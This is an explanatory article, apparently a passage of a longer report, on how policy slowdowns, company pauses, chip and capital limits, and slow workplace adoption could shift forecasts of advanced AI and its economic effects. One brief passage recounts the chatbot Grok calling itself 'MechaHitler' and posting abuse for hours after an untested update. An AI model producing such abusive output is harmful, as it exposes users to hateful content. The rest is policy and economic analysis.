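The choice of parameters also affects which questions readers can use the scenarios to answer. The nine core parameters include a treaty and an arms race, but not public backlash, a recession, chip shortages or a disruption of Taiwan's chip industry. The team classed these as "upstream" causes that act through other parameters. Some still appear as events in the scenarios, such as an invasion of Taiwan in one called Hot War. To estimate how much a chip shortage would delay SAR, a reader would have to add a branch for it.

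### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario's "Plan A", the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready.

In the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips in the late 2020s, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. From the early 2030s, they raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. They stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human geniuses, use these AIs to work on alignment, and allow superintelligence only when they trust the results.

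The countries can't wait indefinitely, because such agreements tend to fail. The New START nuclear treaty and its predecessor lasted for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The group also estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo thinks finding most of the chips is realistic because about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him.

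Critics dispute whether the delay would last that long. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers could still discover an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. A third participant preferred to restrict the chip supply and let algorithms improve, and thought this could gain 15–30 years in many cases. A reader of the project's own page thought the US government would more likely take over its AI companies than leave them in private hands under a deal with China. Nationalisation could delay SAR, or bring it forward if it came with public funding.

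*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting work on superintelligence until it is safe, which could take decades. It acknowledges that the halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets. *AI 2040* includes a version of this proposal as "Plan S".

A small chance of such a long delay has little effect on the median. In the invented example above, a 5% chance of a ten-year delay would add six months to the average delay but move the no-slowdown median by less than a month. Plan A is also less relevant to the 2027 forecasts because the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare, and SAR might already exist by then. The AI Futures Project thinks that without that preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily.

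### Which dates each decision would move

A law or a shortage can have different effects on when a company develops a capability, when it sells that capability and when the economy changes.

| Event | Development inside the company | Release | Economic effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval before release | Little change | Later | Later |
| Limits on research computing power | Later | Later | Later for new abilities, perhaps earlier for existing ones |
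| A company postpones training | Later, unless a rival gets there first | Later | Slightly later |
| A company keeps a finished model internal | Little change, or earlier if more chips go to research | Later | Later |
| A US–China agreement on limits | Later, perhaps by years | Later | Later, though existing AI could still spread |
| A race between companies | Earlier | Earlier | Earlier |
| State funding for a race | Earlier | Earlier or, if secret, later | Either direction |
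| Shortages of capital, chips or power | Later | Later | Later |
| Public opposition | Later if it leads to limits on research | Later if it leads to limits on sales | Later |

Limits on research could bring some economic effects forward because companies would have more computing power left to serve customers. The other economic entries assume that workplaces adopt AI at their usual pace once they can buy it.

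### Laws in the United States and Europe

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on frontier AI that Congress is considering, none of which has become law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so it would mainly affect the release date. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the law might add little delay. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and would probably have the smallest effect on dates, though it would let the government block dangerous models.

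The SAFE AI Act could also delay development inside companies. It would place government evaluators at the companies to test models before internal use, and would let officials limit how fast capabilities or the inputs to AI development grow. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced an outline on 19 November, and the sponsors had published a discussion draft by early December. The bill has one Republican backer.

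Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they would apply only from July 2028, after the dates that Lifland and colleagues expect for SAR. The commerce secretary would, however, get the power to issue emergency orders halting dangerous work almost immediately. For a 2027 forecast, whether the secretary would use that power therefore matters more than the rest of the bill.

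California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December, would apply sooner. From 1 April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Legislators haven't yet set the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the bill might, "quite optimistically", delay the timeline by a year or so.

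The main worry about the bill is its exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, about half of what GPT-4 needed. Algorithms have improved so much that a new model below this limit could probably outperform the older, larger models that companies could still use. Independent checks of the companies' figures wouldn't start until October 2028. The bill also hasn't passed yet, and April is only a month before Kokotajlo's median date for SAR.

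Laws already in force slow development much less. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws require companies to disclose and document their work, which need not take long. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that some policies can reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. Counting every AI law as a delay would therefore make a forecast's dates too late.

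On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers could delay a release in Europe. Their effect on internal research is less clear because some lawyers think a research exemption covers internal tests, the same outlet reported in October.

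### Decisions inside the companies

Anthropic's delay is unusually good evidence because its minimum length, six weeks, is public. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if necessary. The pause directly affects internal development, but it may not delay SAR by its full length, because staff can keep improving existing models while they wait and another company could reach SAR first.

The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Anthropic's internal index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, so during the wait researchers would be using models roughly one point behind the newest. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, the gap would be about 22 points. The 14-day wait should therefore hardly change a forecast unless Anthropic lengthens it or progress becomes much faster.

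Amodei's statements suggest that more delays are possible but that a complete halt isn't planned. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing development "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

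Whether a company slows down also depends on its rivals. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's safety practices will push other companies to adopt similar ones. He thinks this works best when Anthropic leads, but accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to race too. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes, not any one lab, should decide the pace of AI. This gives OpenAI a reason to support legal limits, but not necessarily to slow down alone.

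Employees have put pressure on both companies and governments. The Institute for Progress reports that in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, others want training to stop, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

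Stopping training would delay SAR, but keeping a model internal would delay only its release. In the second case, the company could speed up research with some of the chips it would have needed for customers, although it would lose revenue that could pay for more chips. Outsiders could also mistake the gap in public benchmark scores for a slowdown in research.

A request to pause one kind of research is another borderline case. In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings. Even a full pause on cryptography research would leave most AI research unaffected, so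 it should barely change SAR. However, it could delay the public release of some skills that TED-AI would need.

### Governments and public opinion

The US and Chinese governments have made mixed statements about limiting AI. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and that China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that Trump also told foreign leaders that the US opposes "any form of robust regulation". None of these statements sets a limit or a start date, so they are weak evidence for any particular delay.

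China's position also limits how long the US could slow down alone. The AI Futures Project estimates the US lead at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying US models and methods. It concludes that domestic limits could add about a year to the timeline at most, while an international agreement could add years or even decades. A government that feared losing its lead could end a slowdown early.

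State support could also bring dates forward. In the Centre for Future Generations' Arms Race scenario, a state-backed training run in 2027 produces a noticeable leap in automated research. The Institute for Progress recommends that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in America, which would speed AI up. It also recommends using talks with China to develop guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities, which could slow it down. A forecaster who counted only the second would misjudge where policy is heading.

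In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. People who want guardrails may not want AI development to slow down, but Hashim and colleagues mention a poll by Transformer itself in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. That president will take office in January 2029, so the result is more relevant to later forecasts than to those for 2027.

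### Capital, chips and electricity

The computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing several-fold a year. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios start with growth of 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year, which then slows at different rates. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project projected 3.4-fold growth for the leading company. Both estimates date from April 2025 or earlier.

The Centre lists four physical or technical constraints that could slow growth:

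- Power plants and electricity grids take a long time to build and can face political opposition.
- Factories can produce only so many advanced chips, partly because memory and chip packaging are scarce.
- Developers could run short of good training data.
- Communication delays between chips become more of a problem as training runs get larger.

Epoch AI has estimated that a training run of 10²⁹ operations will probably be feasible by 2030. The Centre takes Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest run completed in 2024. If the largest run grew 3.4-fold a year from the end of 2024, it would reach about 6 × 10²⁸ operations at the end of 2028 and 10²⁹ in about May 2029. On these figures, the 2030 limit would not stop the trend before 2029. However, less computing power will be feasible in 2027 than in 2030, so a shortage could still occur earlier.

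Money could run short sooner, but one quarter of slower growth at Anthropic is weak evidence that AI companies will run out. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That was about 47% more than in the previous quarter, when revenue had grown by about 144%. Growing by 144% every quarter would multiply a company's revenue by 35 in a year. Growing by 47% every quarter would multiply it by 4.7, which is close to the low end of the five- to sevenfold yearly growth that the AI Futures Project expected for the leading company.

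Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, though the payments aren't all due in one year. These contracts make a shortage of computing power less likely in the near term. But if revenue growth slows, the company might have to raise more money, cut other costs or use more of its chips for paying customers to meet its commitments. Using more chips for customers would slow research but help AI spread through the economy.

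### How far these estimates can be trusted

Forecasters have few past cases from which to estimate the chance of a slowdown. No US law limits the pace of AI research, and Anthropic's six weeks is a single example from a company that wants to be known for safety. Arms-control agreements provide some evidence about how long deals last, but they don't show how likely the US and China are to agree on AI. Forecasters should therefore try several values for the chance of a slowdown.

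The variables also affect one another. In the first worked example, a slowdown was equally likely whether AI was advancing quickly or slowly. Suppose instead that fast progress alarms people. If nobody intervenes, AI would still reach the milestone by the end of 2027 in 60% of cases, but a slowdown now happens in 30% of those cases and only 5% of the others. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 20%. If one in six of the fast cases still reaches the milestone in time despite a slowdown, as in the original example, the chance of the milestone by the end of 2027 is:

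(0.6 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.3 × 1/6) = 45%

The answer falls from 50% to 45% because slowdowns now happen mostly in cases where AI would otherwise have reached the milestone. Fast progress can also speed up further progress by attracting investors and convincing governments that they must compete.

Forecasts can also change the decisions they depend on. Lifland and colleagues, who want a pause, have advised a co-sponsor of SB 27. If their warning helps pass a law that delays SAR until 2029, SAR will arrive later than they forecast, even if they were right about what would have happened without the law. Early dates could also lead companies and governments to race, which would help make the forecasts come true.

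A forecaster can reduce this problem by publishing the chance of a slowdown separately from the date advanced AI would arrive without one. Readers could score the first estimate once they knew whether a slowdown had happened. If it had, they couldn't score the date directly, but they could use measurements from before the slowdown to check whether AI had been on course for that date.

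## How long after a capability exists would it change work and the economy?

An AI that can do most office work won't be doing most of it as soon as it is trained. Someone has to build it into a product, firms have to buy the product, and their staff have to change how they work. In the *AI 2027* scenario, this takes a year or two. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect it to take decades.

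### From invention to output

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call a new AI method an invention and a product based on it an innovation. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to companies, social norms and laws.

The table follows this chain but adds a last step, because a firm can reorganise its work without producing more.

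| Step | What has to happen | What can cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a model with the ability | Research time, computing power |
| Product | A company builds the model into usable software | Reliability, cost, links to older software |
| Adoption | A firm buys the product and its staff start using it | Procurement, security checks, trust, training |
| Reorganisation | The firm changes its jobs and procedures | Licensing, liability, review by people |
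| Measurable output | Customers get more or better goods and services | Slower steps elsewhere, limited demand |

Reorganisation tends to take longest. In an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan gives the example of factory electrification. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory, which took decades.

Medicine shows how several causes of delay combine. AI has long been able to transcribe conversations, but the Mozilla Foundation's *In 2025 AI adoption will continue to lag innovation* describes how even simple tools for taking patient notes had problems because they sometimes made things up. For a diagnosis, doctors also face malpractice claims, professional codes and medical device regulation. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023,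 according to American Medical Association figures in Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Those figures predate today's models, but improvements in the models don't change who is liable for a mistake.

### The case for decades, and the replies

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change work and the economy gradually even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system. Neither a breakthrough in mathematics nor a disappointing model is therefore evidence about whether they are right.

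They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Such a delay can disappear quickly. When GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, the use of reasoning models rose dramatically, even though users had learned nothing new.

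The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that caution will not slow adoption much. After an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours, and millions of people went back to asking it factual questions when it returned. This is good evidence that individuals will use unreliable AI, but weaker evidence that hospitals and banks will, because they have regulators and can lose lawsuits.

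Another reply is that sufficiently capable AI could do the integration work itself, including connecting new software to old, training staff and redesigning procedures. Suppose a hospital needs six months to connect a system, 12 for regulatory approval, nine for procurement, three for training and 24 for reorganisation, or 54 months in all. If AI makes the connecting, training and reorganising ten times as fast, those 33 months shrink to about three, but approval and procurement still take 21, so the total falls to about two years. A retailer with the same integration work, no approval step and one month of procurement would go from 34 months to about four. New firms could move faster still, since they have no old procedures to replace.

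The AI Futures Project's main reply was that it expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement through AI research within two to ten years, and to become so capable that the usual limits would no longer matter. The loop could run inside a few companies before most firms had adopted the technology.

According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay implies that each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous one is widely deployed. *Lab vs. Life* also gives the counter-argument that a superhuman coder might have general skills that transfer to other fields without much feedback from real use. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, even though only about a quarter of US businesses use AI at all, which is some evidence that research doesn't have to wait for wide deployment. But AI companies depend on customers for the revenue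 that pays for their chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design can't remove external bottlenecks to building and deploying AI. In September 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere near self-improvement, a judgement that looks weaker after METR's report. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

### How many people and firms use AI

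Surveys give very different figures for AI use because they ask different people and count different things.

| Survey | Respondents | Date | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | US businesses | Latest figure, December 2026 | 25% |
| Gallup | US employees | August 2026 | 53% at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, 16% daily |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people, many of them executives | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% say their organisation uses it regularly in at least one function |

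The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of firms using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, based on a nationally representative survey run every two weeks. The newest figure is 25.0%, from a Goldman Sachs tracker described in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%.

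Small firms pull down the overall adoption rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Older figures are hard to compare with newer ones because the survey question covered AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025 and now covers AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

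Gallup surveys a random sample of employees, which numbered 23,717 in February 2026. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the share using AI at least a few times a year rose from 45% to 53%, and daily use rose from 10% to 16% (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*; Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Reorganisation of work lags behind this adoption. In May 2026, 65% of employees whose employers had introduced AI said it had helped productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, November 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in how much they collaborate.

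*The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), also found a gap between individuals and firms. 80% of respondents thought AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI. That was about the same as a year earlier, even though the share of organisations that had moved beyond pilot projects rose from 38% to 44%. These are respondents' opinions, and managers may struggle to separate AI's effect on profit from other factors. About a fifth said the cost of running AI limited how much they used it.

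Job losses have also come more slowly than managers expected. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half as many reported a reduction in 2026. Lichtenberg reports that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 and for 1,265 in October. These counts exclude jobs that companies never fill.

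Job cuts may also come in bursts. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. Employment could therefore change little for years while AI use rises, then fall sharply in a recession. Investment, by contrast, affects the economy before most firms adopt AI. US spending on AI hardware is already $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP.

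### More code, but few more releases

Lost productivity gains are easiest to trace in software, because each stage of the work leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group would not include people whose AI use went undetected.

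The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level with AI tools, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

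Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. If code and review matter equally at the start, that elasticity gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

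If the amount of review stays the same, multiplying code by 2.8 raises the output of that stage by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both code and review would double output, so an AI that people trusted to review code could have a much larger effect than one that only writes it faster.

The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that the study covers, with little change in the fourth, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hasn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, which could account for a good part of the benefit. McKinsey's survey suggests this omission matters, since 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided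 against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

### Modelling the lag with an adoption curve

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, speeds up as the product becomes familiar, and levels off when most potential users have it. A simple version assumes that the odds of use double at regular intervals:

odds of use = starting odds × 2^(time since release ÷ doubling time)

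share of work done by AI = ceiling × odds ÷ (1 + odds)

The ceiling is the largest share of work that AI could ever do. It may be below 100%, for example because the law reserves some work for people. Gallup's figures give a rough idea of the doubling time. Daily use rose from 10% to 16% in a year, so the odds rose from 0.11 to 0.19, which implies a doubling about every 15 months. The odds for use at least a few times a year are doubling about every 26 months.

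Suppose an AI that can do most office work goes on sale in January 2028 and immediately does 1% of it, a share that can grow to at most 100%. In the slow case, the share has a doubling time of 18 months, which is within the range of Gallup's figures. In the fast case, the doubling time is six months, as might happen if AI did most of the integration work.

| Share of office work done by AI | Odds double every 6 months | Odds double every 18 months |
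|---|---|---|
| 10% | September 2029 | March 2033 |
| 50% | April 2031 | December 2037 |
| 90% | November 2032 | September 2042 |

The speed of adoption changes the 50% date by more than six and a half years. A two-year delay in the capability matters less. If the AI came in January 2030 but spread at the fast rate, it would reach 50% in April 2033, well before the slow case that started in 2028. If it came in 2028 and spread at the slow rate for two years, then at the fast rate, it would reach 50% in August 2032.

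The starting share also has a large effect, and it could be higher at firms that already use AI agents, because they might get the new model as a software update. If the model began with 10% of the work instead of 1%, the 50% date would be 21 months earlier in the fast case and more than five years earlier in the slow one. A 70% ceiling on the model's share would delay that date by eight months in the fast case and two years in the slow one.

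An adoption curve for work should start from the share of work hours that involve AI, which is much smaller than the share of people who use it. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides, which are based on the essay, cite figures showing that 40% of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. At the slow rate, adoption would take less than 11 months to go from 40% to 50%, but more than eight years to go from 2% to 50%.

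These dates illustrate the method and are not forecasts. Surveys of how many people use a chatbot are weak evidence of how quickly firms would hand whole jobs to a much better AI. The curve also treats the AI as fixed, although later versions would be cheaper and more capable. If an intelligence explosion followed within months, a curve based on past adoption would probably be far too slow.

### Which forecasts concern capability and which concern impact

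Most of the prominent forecasts for 2027 and 2028 concern capability.

| What the forecast concerns | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ability inside an AI company | Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), OpenAI's target for March 2028 |
| Ability in general | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), Christiano's superintelligence, AI Impacts' dates for tasks and occupations, Alexander's AGI |
| A product on sale | LEAP's AGI |
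| Use | Forecasts of AI companies' revenue, LEAP's forecast of the share of work tasks done with AI's help |
| Economic effects | The automated economy of about 2029 in *AI 2027*, Goldman's estimate of displaced workers, Narayanan and Kapoor's decades |

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can sound like forecasts about employment. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. People could still hold nearly all of those jobs when such an AI first exists. AI Impacts likewise asked when occupations would be fully automatable, which is earlier than when employers would have automated them.

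A forecaster can turn a capability forecast into an impact forecast by adding a range of adoption lags to the range of capability dates, just as they can add delays from a possible slowdown. The two ranges aren't independent, because more capable AI could do more of its own integration.

The distinction also affects how to judge the 2027 forecasts at the end of that year. If daily use of AI at work keeps growing at its recent rate, Gallup's figure will be about 28% in December 2027. That figure would not indicate whether a SAR was already working inside one company.
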